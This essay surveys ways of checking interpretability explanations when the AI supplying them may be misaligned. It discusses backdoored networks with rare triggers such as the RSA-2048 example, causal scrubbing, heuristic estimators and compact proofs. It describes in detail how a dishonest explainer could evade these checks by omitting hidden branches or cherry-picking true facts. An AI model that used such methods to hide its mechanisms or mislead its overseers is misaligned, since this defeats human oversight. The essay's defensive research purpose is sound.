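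One common method is the interchange intervention. Suppose a sentence introduces Juana and Kristi, and then Kristi gives something to someone. The network should name Juana as the recipient. One explanation might be that one group of activations records whether the giver was the first or the second person introduced, and that later layers use this record to choose the other name. The tester runs the network on a second sentence, in which the first person introduced is the giver, and copies that group of activations into the run on the first sentence. If the explanation is right, the answer changes from Juana to Kristi. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the predicted answer.

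A perfect score is good evidence that the named activations can control the answer, but weaker evidence that they normally do. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute over interventions that may activate dormant pathways, parts of the network that play no role in ordinary runs. An explanation based on such an intervention would misrepresent the mechanism even though it correctly predicts the intervention's effect. Defenders of the method replied that an explanation is still useful if it lets people predict and control the network.

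The check also provides little evidence about parts that the explanation leaves out. In the network with one hidden branch, g handles ordinary inputs and h handles the trigger. Swapping g's activations between ordinary inputs only produces other behaviour of g. An explainer that describes g correctly would score 100% without h ever running.

### Replacing everything an explanation calls irrelevant

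Causal scrubbing, which the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published in 2022, extends the test to the omitted parts. The explanation has to state which parts of the network matter and what information each of them carries. The tester then makes every replacement that should be harmless if the explanation is complete:

- A part that supposedly carries some piece of information receives its activations from another input for which that information is the same. A component that only records who the giver is, for instance, could receive its activations from any sentence with the same giver.
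- A part that supposedly doesn't matter receives its activations from a randomly chosen input.

The tester applies these rules backwards from the output through the whole network, then compares the scrubbed network's loss with the original's. A common score is the share of performance that the scrubbed network keeps. If the original network has a loss of 1.0, a baseline with randomly shuffled outputs has 5.0 and the scrubbed network has 1.4, the score is (5.0 − 1.4)/(5.0 − 1.0), or 90%.

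It is much harder to pass this test by describing only one part well. If the explanation omits a second mechanism that contributes to the answers on the test inputs, random activations will disrupt that mechanism and the loss will rise. On ordinary inputs, the test's main weakness is that its score is an average. A replacement can improve some answers and worsen others, and these effects can cancel out, so the tester should also compare the two networks' outputs on each input.

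However, causal scrubbing has the same weakness as the other checks when the trigger is rare. Suppose that, according to the explanation, h is irrelevant. If no test input contains the trigger, h is inactive on all of them, so replacing its values on one input with those from another changes nothing. If one test input per million contains the trigger, scrubbing causes about two discrepancies per million runs. One occurs when it removes h's activity from the triggered input, and the other when it copies that activity into an ordinary input. Even if each discrepancy adds 10 to the loss, the average loss rises by only 0.00002. The score in the example above would fall from 90% to 89.9995%.

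### What random tests can rule out

If the judge looked at every failure individually, the average would not matter, because a single leaked password or act of sabotage would be enough to reject the explanation. But the tests would still have to include such a failure. If one input in a million contains the trigger, 100,000 independent random tests have about a 90.5% chance of never including it.

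A test that finds no failures supports only a weak claim about the failure rate. For example, the true rate might be one in a million, and a test of 100,000 cases might find no failures. This result rules out a rate p at the 95% level if p would have produced at least one failure in at least 95% of such tests, which means that (1 − p)^100,000 is at most 0.05. The smallest such p is about 3 in 100,000, thirty times the true rate.

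| Random tests | Chance of never seeing the trigger | 95% upper bound after zero failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99.0% | 300 per million |
| 100,000 | 90.5% | 30 per million |
| 1,000,000 | 36.8% | 3 per million |
| 3,000,000 | 5.0% | 1 per million |

The result should barely change the judge's estimate. Suppose the judge initially gives a 10% chance that the network has a branch with this trigger rate. After 100,000 tests without a failure, the probability is 0.1 × 0.905/(0.1 × 0.905 + 0.9), or about 9.1%. Over the next 100 million requests from the same distribution, the branch will run about 100 times if it exists.

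Running three million tests may be feasible with short prompts and automatic grading, but it is much less feasible when each test is a long task for an AI agent or when causal scrubbing requires many extra runs per input. The calculation also assumes that the trigger is as common in testing as in use. Hilton's *Low probability estimation* gives the example of a network that estimates the current year from everything it reads and behaves well until it concludes that 2032 has arrived. The rate of the trigger in ordinary text is close to zero before 2032 and could be close to one afterwards. A tester can change the dates on newspaper articles, but a capable network may notice other inconsistencies and conclude that it is being tested.

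### A trigger that nobody can produce in advance

Christiano gives an example in which even a tester who knows what the trigger is cannot produce it. RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number, the product of two large primes that nobody has publicly found. Suppose a network behaves perfectly until its input contains these primes, and then tries to take control. The network can easily recognise them by multiplying two numbers and comparing the result with RSA-2048, but finding them is far beyond current public methods. A random number of the right length has less than a one in 10^300 chance of being a factor, so for practical purposes no test distribution contains the trigger.

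The example was aimed at adversarial training, in which one system searches for inputs that make another misbehave and developers then train the misbehaviour away. That search would have to factor the number. Every check that relies on running the network on real inputs, including causal scrubbing, faces the same obstacle. A network would also have a reason to choose such a rule, because the factors are a signal that testers cannot fake and that would eventually appear in the world if computers or algorithms became good enough to find them.

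The record for factoring numbers of this kind has risen quickly in 2026. On 19 September, Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, published the two 135-digit factors of an 896-bit number, which he found with help from Anthropic's Claude. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) notes that RSA-2048 is still out of reach of conventional computers. The tracking website *Is RSA broken?* (2026) attributes the year's records to faster engineering and estimates that RSA-2048 would take about 35 billion times as much work as RSA-896 with the same algorithm. It still listed RSA-2048 as unbroken on 1 December. In late November, rumours that an AI company had broken 2048-bit RSA became linked to a forthcoming Anthropic paper, but *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the paper concerned other encryption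 methods.

For example, a network triggered by the factors of RSA-896 would have passed every test possible with public knowledge until 19 September. After that, anyone could have copied the trigger from a web page. Factoring RSA-2048 would not solve this problem, because the trigger could be the solution to any of countless other puzzles that are hard to solve and easy to check.

The example is contrived, and Christiano's point is about what testing can guarantee. There is no evidence that ordinary training produces a rule like this. Less exotic triggers, such as a convincing sign that nobody is monitoring the network, could be almost as hard for a tester to reproduce.

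### Incompatible explanations with perfect scores

So far the explanation has been accurate about the parts it covers. Recent work shows that an explanation can also be wrong about those parts and still survive testing, because several contradictory explanations can all pass the same check.

Méloux and colleagues looked for this in networks small enough to examine exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler operations, such as "either input, and not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first". If the network has a single mechanism, a good check should pick out one of these and locate it in the network.

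The researchers first listed the network's circuits and ran each one with everything else removed. Eighty-five circuits had an error of zero, meaning they gave the same answer as the full network on every input. For each of these, the researchers then assigned logic operations to the neurons, keeping only assignments consistent with the neurons' activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that implement them. They found 159 ways to match the algorithms to the network with an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100%, including some for each algorithm.

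As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic operations at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four operations. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

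These are toy networks, and some of the "incompatible" explanations place the same algorithm in different neurons, a difference that may not matter much to a judge. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models might behave differently, but argue that anyone who claims they do would have to show why the problem disappears with scale.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show that the problem becomes extreme if the explainer has enough freedom in translating between the network and the proposed algorithm. Information in a network is often spread over many neurons. Testers therefore apply a reversible transformation to a layer's activations, swap some of the transformed numbers, reverse the transformation and let the network finish. They usually train the transformation to make the swaps succeed. Sutter and colleagues prove that for any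 algorithm and any network, some transformation gives a perfect score, provided that five assumptions hold:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as finite texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
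- The network solves the task.

The middle assumptions explain why the result holds. Each layer contains enough information to identify the input, and some setting of its activations produces each possible output. A sufficiently complicated transformation can therefore compute the answer the algorithm would give after a swap and insert activations that produce this answer. The transformation then performs the computation that the explanation attributes to the network.

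The theorem guarantees only that such a transformation exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it works on new inputs. But the experiments came close to the theoretical result. Sutter and colleagues trained transformations on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, using the task of completing sentences with the right name, and scored them on held-out examples. The transformations reached 100% accuracy on models whose weights were still random, and could also match the algorithm to trained models with 31 million and 70 million parameters, which never learned the task. The fifth assumption is false in both cases, so the check can be misleading even where the theorem doesn't apply.

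Not every algorithm passed. In a simpler task that compares pairs of inputs, an algorithm that starts by copying the first input scored about 50% with every transformation tried, probably because even the most flexible transformation was too small. The practical risk therefore depends on how much freedom the explainer has. A misaligned explainer that could choose both the algorithm and the transformation might get a perfect score for an innocent explanation of almost any network.

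One response is that a judge needs useful explanations and can accept more than one. Méloux and colleagues discuss this position, which is reasonable when all the candidates make the same predictions about the cases that matter. It is less reassuring when the judge is worried about a trigger, because two explanations can agree on every test input, and so receive identical scores, but disagree on the one input that activates the hidden branch.

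### Choosing the tests after the explanation

The simplest fix is for the judge to record the explanation, including any transformation it relies on, before drawing the test inputs and choosing the interventions. This prevents the explainer from fitting its explanation to the test, or from trying many explanations and submitting one that passes by chance. If each false explanation has a 1% chance of passing a known test, an explainer that tries 100 independent ones has about a 63% chance of finding at least one that passes. That explanation would still have only a 1% chance of passing a fresh test.

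The judge needs new tests each time, because an explainer that sees the results can use them in its next attempt. The explanation must also be precise enough for someone else to derive predictions from it. Many text reports are too vague for this. For example, "this component helps with tone" is compatible with almost any outcome.

The judge should also limit the transformation. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, linear transformations approached a perfect match only after full training, and their accuracy followed the model's own ability at the task. The most flexible transformations matched almost perfectly from the start of training. Linear transformations are therefore more informative, but they miss information that the network stores non-linearly, and there is evidence that some information is stored that way. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to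 choose how much complexity to allow. A simple safeguard is to repeat the check on a copy of the network with random weights. If the explanation scores equally well there, its score is not evidence that it is correct.

Fresh tests do little against the deliberate omission of h, because a random selection of inputs will probably contain no trigger.

### Searching for inputs where the explanation fails

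The judge can instead look for failures, for example by importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the suspected failure more common and then corrects for the change. If the judge can find a distribution in which the trigger is 1,000 times as common, the trigger will appear about 100 times in 100,000 tests rather than 0.1 times. Weighting each failure by 1/1,000 recovers the original rate, since 100 × 1/1,000 ÷ 100,000 is one in a million.

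Hilton describes an experiment of this type on language models with one to four layers. The rare event was the model ranking one particular word, such as "tree", as the most likely next word. The researchers chose words that ranked first on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs, and gave each estimation method about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model. To learn the true rates, they ran the model a billion times, which is practical only for very small models. The best methods were two forms of importance sampling that followed the model's gradients towards inputs more likely to produce the word. Next best was a method that analysed the activations in the last hidden layer. All three did better than plain random sampling.

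The searchers in this experiment knew exactly which output they were looking for, and they could use gradients to find which changes to the input would help. A judge may have only a vague idea of what the harmful behaviour would be, and a hidden trigger may give no gradient to follow. In Hilton's example, a branch of the network runs when a hash of the input begins with a long row of zeros. A hash is a scrambled summary that is easy to compute and hard to reverse. Changing the input slightly changes the hash completely, so a near miss looks no different from any other input.

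For triggers such as the year 2032, Hilton suggests searching for a distribution of inputs instead of a single convincing one. The tester might not know who will be president in 2032, but could randomise the name and other details so that at least some combinations look plausible to the network. Plain testing would still have to find one of those combinations. The kind of estimator ARC hopes to build might only need to detect that several conditions could hold together. It could in principle handle even a distribution described indirectly, such as "inputs whose hash begins with zeros".

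### Accounting for the whole computation

Both of these repairs test the network at selected points. A stricter judge could require the explanation to cover the whole network. Méloux and colleagues suggest moving toward such a standard, which would require an explanation to account for every state of the network and give a causal reason for excluding each component it leaves out. Causal scrubbing partly meets this standard, but only for the states that arise on the test inputs.

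Formal verification can cover more than individually tested inputs. Ladner and Althoff took the activations that a set of reworded sentences produces at one layer and enclosed them in a continuous region. They then used a verification program to prove an upper limit on how far the stand-in network can differ from the original anywhere in that region, including at the infinitely many points that were never tested. When they retrained a sparse autoencoder for one layer of GPT-2 to take this limit into account, the limit fell by about 90%.

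The guarantee is still local, because the regions surround known sentences and their rewordings, and a trigger may look nothing like them. The program checks layers separately because its estimates become too loose if it follows the region through the whole model. Linking the layers into one proof would mean enlarging the regions, by a factor of about five for the GPT-2 layer in question. Even after retraining, the program could guarantee only that two or three of a sentence's top 20 features would stay in the top 20 after rewording. Ladner and Althoff also warn that a faithful stand-in can be incomplete, because a network with too few features might never represent an unsafe feature.

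To help find a hidden branch, an explanation should above all state, based on the weights, what would activate the parts of the network that stay inactive throughout testing, and what those parts would then do. Only this approach could expose Christiano's example. The network in that example has to store RSA-2048 in some form and compare a product with it. A judge who knew where the comparison took place could force its result to "equal" and watch what the network did next, without knowing the factors.

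The demand takes a lot of work to meet because most inactive parts are probably harmless. They may handle rare languages or unusual file formats, and someone has to explain each of them or accept the loss of ability from removing it. Forcing activations can also produce harmful behaviour that no real input would cause, so there will be some false alarms. And if the explainer doesn't reveal where the branch is, the judge has to search for it. Testing a million components one at a time may be feasible, but a branch might run only when two particular components are active together, and a million components form about 500 billion pairs.

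## Checking formal explanations built from true but selected facts

Running a network on test inputs cannot reveal a hidden branch if nobody can produce the trigger. A formal explanation could in principle reveal it, because the explanation is given as an advice string to a heuristic estimator, which works from the network's weights and needs no example of the trigger. But the estimator accounts only for the structure described in the advice string. A misaligned explainer could cherry-pick true facts that together push the estimate away from the truth, and a judge who checked every fact in the string would find nothing wrong.

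### Proofs and heuristic arguments

A proof checker is a program that reads a mathematical statement and a supposed proof or disproof of it. It returns "true" for a valid proof, "false" for a valid disproof and "don't know" for anything else. The judge can rely on the result no matter who wrote the proof. A dishonest explainer can withhold proofs, but it cannot get the checker to accept a false statement.

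Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, proposed the heuristic estimator as a counterpart to the proof verifier for arguments that fall short of proof. It always returns a number, even when given no arguments. It takes a set of arguments because no single one settles the question. If Alice gives a reason to think a quantity is large and Bob gives a reason to think it is small, the estimator has to combine the two.

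Its default guesses come from the presumption of independence, which treats two things as unrelated until an argument connects them. For example, a random whole number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, both are true with probability about 1/(ln N)², so there should be about N/(ln N)² such pairs. The same reasoning gives the same estimate for x and x + 1, but 2 and 3 are the only such pair, because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. Once someone points this out, the estimate falls to one pair. For x and x + 2, the known corrections raise the estimate by about 30%.

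The presumption of independence can fail in the same way when the subject is a network. In an example from ARC, a detector classifies an output as catastrophic only if three conditions hold, and each condition holds for one input in a million. If the three are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. But if a single trigger causes all three, the real chance is one in a million, which is a trillion times the estimate. An explainer that described the three conditions correctly but left out the trigger would have said nothing false.

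### The properties of a good estimator

Christiano and colleagues list six properties that an estimator should have:

- Its estimate of a fixed number is that number.
- Its estimate of aX + bY is a times its estimate of X plus b times its estimate of Y.
- It respects proofs. Anyone with a proof that X is at least zero can turn it into an argument that keeps the estimate of X at zero or above, whatever other arguments the estimator reads.
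- Irrelevant arguments make no difference.
- Repeating or reordering arguments makes no difference.
- If no argument connects X and Y, its estimate of XY is its estimate of X times its estimate of Y.

Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties. Their best candidate, cumulant propagation, follows averages, correlations and more complex relationships through a computation one step at a time. It tracks only the relationships included in a given argument and treats the others as zero. This method has every property except respect for proofs. Suppose that X, Y and Z each have a variance of 1, and the argument includes a correlation of 0.9 between X and Y and between Y and Z, but omits the correlation between X and Z. The method then calculates the variance of X − 2Y + Z as 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −1.2, although a variance can never be negative. A better default for the missing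 correlation would be 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which gives a variance of 0.42. They could fill such gaps sensibly in simple cases, but they had no efficient method for more complex relationships.

A seventh property, monotonic improvement, is deliberately absent. It would require that no additional argument ever moves the estimate further from the truth:

|Ẽ(X, π\*, π₁, …, πₙ) − X| ≤ |Ẽ(X, π₁, …, πₙ) − X|

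Here Ẽ is the estimator, X is the quantity, π₁ to πₙ are the arguments it already has and π\* is the new one. Valid proofs have a property like this, because each one can only narrow the range of possible answers. Christiano and colleagues do not expect any estimator to have it. Suppose that A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and that the estimator has no information about them, so it estimates their sum as 0. A proof that A = 1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, and the valid proof has increased the error from 1 to 2. An honest explainer can cause this by bad luck, but an explainer that knows the answer can usually cause it on purpose.

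### Cherry-picking twenty digits

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the task of estimating the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of 101 through 120. The square root of 101 is 10.049875…, so its digit is 5. With no arguments favoring one digit over another, the estimator sets each to 4.5, the average of 0 to 9, and the sum to 20 × 4.5 = 90. Each proof of a digit replaces one 4.5 with the real value. After all twenty proofs, the estimate equals the true sum, 78.

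An explainer can push the estimate up by proving only the nine digits that are 5 or more, which belong to 101, 104, 109, 110 and 112 to 116 and add up to 60. The estimator keeps the other eleven at 4.5 and returns 60 + 11 × 4.5 = 109.5. Every proven statement is true, but the estimator's error grows from 12 to 31.5. The explainer can instead push the estimate down by proving only the other eleven digits.

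| Digits that the explainer proves | Estimate | Error | Range that the proofs guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 12 | 0 to 180 |
| All twenty | 78 | 0 | 78 |
| The nine that are 5 or more | 109.5 | 31.5 | 60 to 159 |
| The eleven that are below 5 | 58.5 | 19.5 | 18 to 99 |

The last column shows the range a judge could conclude for the sum by treating the same arguments strictly as proofs. This range always contains the true sum, and the explainer's choice of facts can only leave it wider than necessary. The estimator gives a much more precise answer, but the explainer can put that answer almost anywhere between 58.5 and 109.5.

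The problem gets worse as the number of terms grows. With a million random digits, the default guess of 4.5 million would typically be wrong by about 2,900, because high and low digits largely cancel out. An explainer that proved the values of only those digits that are 5 or more would raise the estimate by about 1.25 million. In general, if chance gives a sum of n terms an error of about ε, selection can produce an error of about ε√n. The estimate recovers only after it includes a large share of all the terms. A large network's behaviour also depends on an enormous number of small contributions, and no judge could ask for them all.

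### The missing convergence bound

An adversary can sometimes keep moving the estimate by adding arguments, however many good arguments the estimator has already been given. An appendix to the 2022 paper gives examples. In one, the quantity is an infinite sum that almost certainly has a finite value, but someone who selects which terms to compute can push the estimate as high or as low as they like, no matter how many terms have already been computed. Christiano and colleagues also construct a quantity that provably lies between −1 and 1, and show that selected arguments can still drive the estimate close to either end and back again forever. Opposing arguments from a critic do not fix the problem in general.

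Christiano and colleagues open the appendix by suggesting that a weaker guarantee of convergence may be achievable, but they never state one as a formula. They conclude only that the failures seem to affect "poorly behaved" quantities, and they suspect that some condition like absolute convergence separates these from the rest. A sum converges absolutely if it would stay finite even with every term made positive, so the terms not yet computed eventually become too small to matter. The researchers do not know how to define such a condition for estimators in general, and nobody has shown that the chance of a catastrophe in a trained network would satisfy it.

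Two formal statements elsewhere in the paper come closest to the missing bound. One is a goal for the whole project. For any sound heuristic argument that a quantity is about μ, there should be a formal version that keeps the estimate near μ even if an adversary adds misleading arguments. The other concerns the length of the arguments needed to support a true statement φ. For any set of misleading arguments π⁻, there should be a correction π⁺ such that

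|π⁺| − log Ẽ(φ, π⁻, π⁺) < |φ| + |π⁻| + δ

The vertical bars stand for length and δ is a constant. The left side adds the length of the correction to the surprise that remains after the estimator receives it. A longer misleading argument may therefore need a longer correction. Christiano and colleagues offer this as a plausible conjecture, but doubt that the |π⁻| term fully deals with cherry-picking. Even if it did, an advice string the size of a large network might need a correction of similar size, and the judge would need someone able and willing to find it.

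### Allowing for how the explainer chose

A judge who knew how the explainer selected its arguments could learn from what it left out. If the judge knows that the explainer proves every digit of 5 or more, the eleven digits without a proof must lie between 0 and 4, with an average of about 2. The corrected estimate is 60 + 11 × 2 = 82, which is closer to the truth than the original guess. Christiano and colleagues recommend this reasoning for arguments from an untrusted source, but point out that a heuristic estimator cannot do it, because it makes no assumptions about where its arguments came from.

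The correction can also backfire if the explainer discovers the judge's assumption. The explainer could then reveal no digits, and the judge would guess 20 × 2 = 40, an error of 38.

Letting the judge choose which facts the explainer must prove is safer. If the judge picks nine of the twenty digits at random, the estimate will average 9 × 3.9 + 11 × 4.5 = 84.6, since the true digits average 3.9. If the explainer refused to prove one of them, that would be a warning sign. In a network, the judge could ask how randomly chosen components interact. Random selection works well for errors spread over many components but will probably miss a single rare branch.

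### Scoring explanations by surprise

Surprise accounting, the method that reduced the surprise of ARC's 256-case circuit to 23 bits, is one possible way to expose a cherry-picked explanation. It adds the surprise of the explanation itself to the surprise of the behaviour once the explanation is known, both measured in bits. The explanation's surprise counts its free parameters and the times it happened to work out for no apparent reason. ARC compares the first quantity to the length of a proof and the second to the looseness of the bound it proves. ARC also suggests a stopping rule based on comparing the total with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

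Surprise accounting exposes the cherry-picked digits, provided the judge already knows the true sum. If all twenty digits are random, a sum of exactly 78 has a probability of about 2%, or 5.6 bits of surprise. Once the nine high digits are given, the remaining eleven have to add up to only 18, which has a probability of about 0.013%, or 13 bits. The selected facts make the true sum more surprising, so a search that minimised total surprise would reject them.

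This makes the method useful when searching for explanations of behaviour that has already been measured, such as a network's performance in training. But the judge wants an estimate of something unknown, such as how often a network will cause a catastrophe, and nobody can calculate how surprising the true value is without knowing it.

### Making errors unpredictable

The 2024 paper that contains the digits example also proposes that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. A forecaster who expects to raise tomorrow's forecast should raise today's instead. Christiano and colleagues turn this into a rule called iterated estimation. If G(Y | Π) is the estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π, and Π′ is a smaller set taken from Π, then

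G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

In other words, an estimator given only Π′ should estimate that its output given all of Π would equal its current estimate. A second rule, error orthogonality, requires the estimator to estimate zero correlation between its error and any estimate it could already have made. If the correlation weren't zero, adding some multiple of that earlier estimate would improve the result.

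These rules help to identify a coherent estimator, but they don't prevent cherry-picking. Before reading the dishonest explainer's nine proofs, the digit estimator would predict that its estimate after reading them will be 9 × 4.5 + 11 × 4.5 = 90. This equals its present estimate, as the rule requires. After it reads the proofs, its estimate rises to 109.5. The rule doesn't prevent this because it compares estimates for a given list of arguments, and the explainer chose the list after looking at the digits.

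Christiano and colleagues also study accuracy, a related property requiring the average error to be zero over a known distribution of problems. Accuracy is easier to test, but it too gives no guarantee when an adversary selects arguments for one particular problem. It can also take a lot of computation to achieve. For one apparently simple task, estimating the average product of several correlated normal variables, they prove that computing an accurate linear estimator is at least as hard as counting the solutions to a general logic puzzle. They conjecture that no accurate estimator for the task is practical to compute, although approximate accuracy is possible under some assumptions.

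### Asking random questions

To guard against advice that just states the answer, ARC asks about randomly chosen contexts. This is part of ARC's matching sampling principle, the conjecture that an estimator with good advice can do at least as well as random sampling with the same amount of computation.

Random questions also reveal some cherry-picking. Suppose the judge holds the nine proofs fixed and then asks for the sum of a random ten of the twenty digits. The estimator will be too high by 15.75 on average, half of its total error. If the judge works out the true answers to a few dozen such questions, it will be clear that the estimates tend to be too high. To pass this test, an explainer has to supply advice that is accurate for typical questions.

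A question about the chance of a catastrophe is atypical, however. Accuracy in every context would be impossible, because if the context were a computer program, a fixed advice string would have to explain every program anyone could write. ARC therefore requires accuracy only on average over contexts, so a misaligned explainer could give honest advice about almost everything and slant only the advice about the trigger. Christiano acknowledged in 2026 that one explanation about as large as the network should be enough for typical questions, but that a very specific question taking n bits to state may need another n bits of advice. A judge who asks about one particular disaster would need to know who supplied those extra bits.

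### The rule against extrapolation

ARC requires a "mechanistic" estimator, which may not assume that unexamined behaviour resembles behaviour it has examined. ARC applies this rule to the whole network, its parts, and anything an analyst builds from them. For example, if two neurons are correlated on 100 samples, the estimator may not assume that they are correlated in general.

ARC illustrates the rule with the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, or about a billion. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. A sampler tests some numbers at random and reports their average. A mechanistic estimator adds up the scores of the numbers it has tested, treats the rest as averaging zero, and divides by 2³⁰. If 1,000 tested numbers all scored +1, the sampler would report 1 and the mechanistic estimator would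 report about 0.000001. The mechanistic estimator may also choose which numbers to test at random, as long as it doesn't use their scores to estimate the others.

This gives some protection against hand-picked examples, because an explainer could present 1,000 cases of good behaviour and hardly change the estimate. In the digit example, an estimator that extrapolated from the nine high digits would put the total at 20 × 60/9, or about 133, an error of 55 instead of 31.5.

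But the estimator still has to use some default for what it hasn't examined, and an explainer can exploit that default. ARC's aim of dividing an estimate into "subjectively" uncorrelated pieces has the same weakness. Pieces meet this standard if a capable reasoner with limited computing power would see no reason to connect them. The three conditions in the catastrophe detector meet it until someone mentions the trigger that links them. ARC accepts that such an estimator can perform terribly when its independence assumptions are false, but claims that there is always an argument that would correct the error. A judge who depends on a misaligned explainer also needs that argument to reach the estimator, so the claim is reassuring only if something other than the explainer searched for structure.

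### Explanations that stop too early

An explainer can also mislead by presenting a conclusion as a fact that needs no explanation. Matolcsi worried that a search might accept "it behaves well when asked" as such a fact, as readily as it accepts that "Obama" follows "Barack". For a deceptive network, a useful explanation would have to break good behaviour down into parts, for instance that the network is pursuing power and that pretending to be helpful in tests is a way to get it. Matolcsi did not see how ARC's methods could lead to a language in which a search would find this explanation.

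He saw the same difficulty in explanations that appeal to someone's goals. People expect to find food in a shop because its staff are competent and stocking shelves is their job, and this explanation is usually good enough. Explaining an AI that guards a diamond in the same way is dangerous. The explanation would be that the cameras will show the diamond because the AI is competent and has the goal of making them show it, which is equally true whether the AI protects the diamond or tampers with the cameras.

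In his 2026 reply, Christiano agreed that ARC's earlier position was concerning. ARC had expected to accept some facts about pure computation as brute facts, such as the rule that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. It might then have accepted a network's honesty without explanation too. ARC now allows brute facts only about the data, so it should be possible to calculate from a chess network's weights how much losing a queen reduces its chance of beating a particular opponent, and more accurately than by playing out games.

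For facts about the training data, Christiano prefers simple ones. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" takes up a tiny share of a network's weights, whereas "this network always behaves well when asked" is about as complicated as the network itself, because its truth depends on everything the network does. The second claim could be a basic fact about the data only if something had filtered out every case in which the network misbehaved, and no reasonable learning method would adopt such a complicated hypothesis. Some facts have no simpler form, such as the values of a randomly chosen function. But a network can only be misaligned if it does interesting internal work, and Christiano expects the results of that work to have an explanation.

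Surprise accounting shows roughly why this might work. ARC accepts a mere list of facts as an explanation only if no other explanation has a lower total surprise. If a network was equally likely to behave well or badly on each of a million prompts, a list of its good behaviour would have a total surprise of a million bits. An account of the mechanism that produces the behaviour should have a much lower total, so a search for the least surprising explanation would strongly favour such an account.

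Christiano also gave a new answer to the worry that a search might be wasted on unimportant details. ARC now plans a family of estimators with different computing budgets. The advice string describes the structure the network learned, and an estimator with a larger budget computes more of the remaining detail itself.

The reply makes a lazy search less likely to stop too early, but it does less to guard against a dishonest explainer. "It behaves well when asked" is short in English, and it becomes long only in a formal language that ties a statement's length to the network's complexity. ARC does not have that language yet. Christiano also says that ARC has not tested its way of separating facts about the data from facts about the network, and cannot do so until it can explain networks in purely computational settings. Matolcsi had already answered a similar defence by arguing that a preference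 for simplicity explains why networks learn so well but doesn't ensure that an explanation will include scheming. A network's hidden aims may be irrelevant to its performance in training, and including them may not make the explanation any simpler. He has since said that he no longer follows the work closely enough to respond in detail.

### How far proofs reach

All these difficulties would disappear if the explainer could supply proofs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested how far this is possible with small transformers, the type of network behind language models, trained to pick the largest of K numbers. The researchers used their understanding of how the networks do this to prove lower bounds on the networks' accuracy. They wrote 102 computer-assisted proof strategies and checked that the proofs carried over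 to networks trained from 151 random starting points and with four values of K.

The method turns an explanation into a verifier, a program that takes the network's weights and the explanation and returns a guaranteed lower bound on the network's accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a trade-off between a tight bound, which is close to the real accuracy, and a compact proof, which is quick to check. Running the network on every possible input gives the exact accuracy but takes far too long for any large network. A bound of 0% takes no work to prove, but it is useless. A good explanation makes it possible to prove a tighter bound with the same amount of work.

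Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and that more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. Compact proofs therefore give a judge a check the explainer cannot cheat, since an explanation that is wrong or leaves something out makes the bound looser but never false.

The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. A network's parts affect one another in countless small ways that follow no pattern. These effects mostly cancel out, but a proof has to allow for the worst case of each one, and these worst-case errors add up from one step to the next. ARC, which supported this work, later produced a heuristic explanation of the same type of network, which estimates the errors instead of bounding them. ARC reports that its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds were.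 The gain in precision comes from the presumption of independence, which also makes cherry-picking possible.

*Evaluating Explanations* lists later work on compact proofs by Wu and colleagues in 2024 and Jaburi and colleagues in 2025, but no one has proved a useful bound of this kind for a large language model. Even a very good bound might not rule out a hidden branch. If a proof guaranteed that a network behaves correctly on 99.9% of inputs, the remaining 0.1% would be a thousand times larger than the share needed for a branch triggered by one input in a million. To rule out that branch, the proof would have to guarantee correct behavior on more than 99.9999% of inputs.

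Heuristic estimators now work well on larger networks, but only untrained ones. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes an improved form of cumulant propagation for layered networks with random weights. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of random sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic, although it often took longer to run because nobody had optimised the code. It also sometimes estimated the probability of a one-in-100N event to within 30%, using about as much arithmetic as N random samples, which would almost always miss the event.

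These networks need no advice string, so an explainer has nothing to cherry-pick. The method starts with a simple statistical picture of the activations and tracks only the lowest-order departures from it, which is enough when the weights are random. In a trained network, particular higher-order relationships can matter much more. ARC expects to need advice that specifies which ones to track and changes at every training step, but it doesn't yet have a method for producing this advice. If the estimator still treats untracked relationships as zero, whoever writes the advice can hide a relationship by leaving it out.

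## Asking a second AI to find the flaw

An explainer may hide a mechanism by leaving it out, so the judge can ask a second AI, called the critic, to look for what is missing. In a debate, the explainer defends its explanation, the critic attacks it, and the judge decides who is right. The judge doesn't have to understand the whole explanation, because the two AIs narrow their disagreement to one step that the judge can verify.

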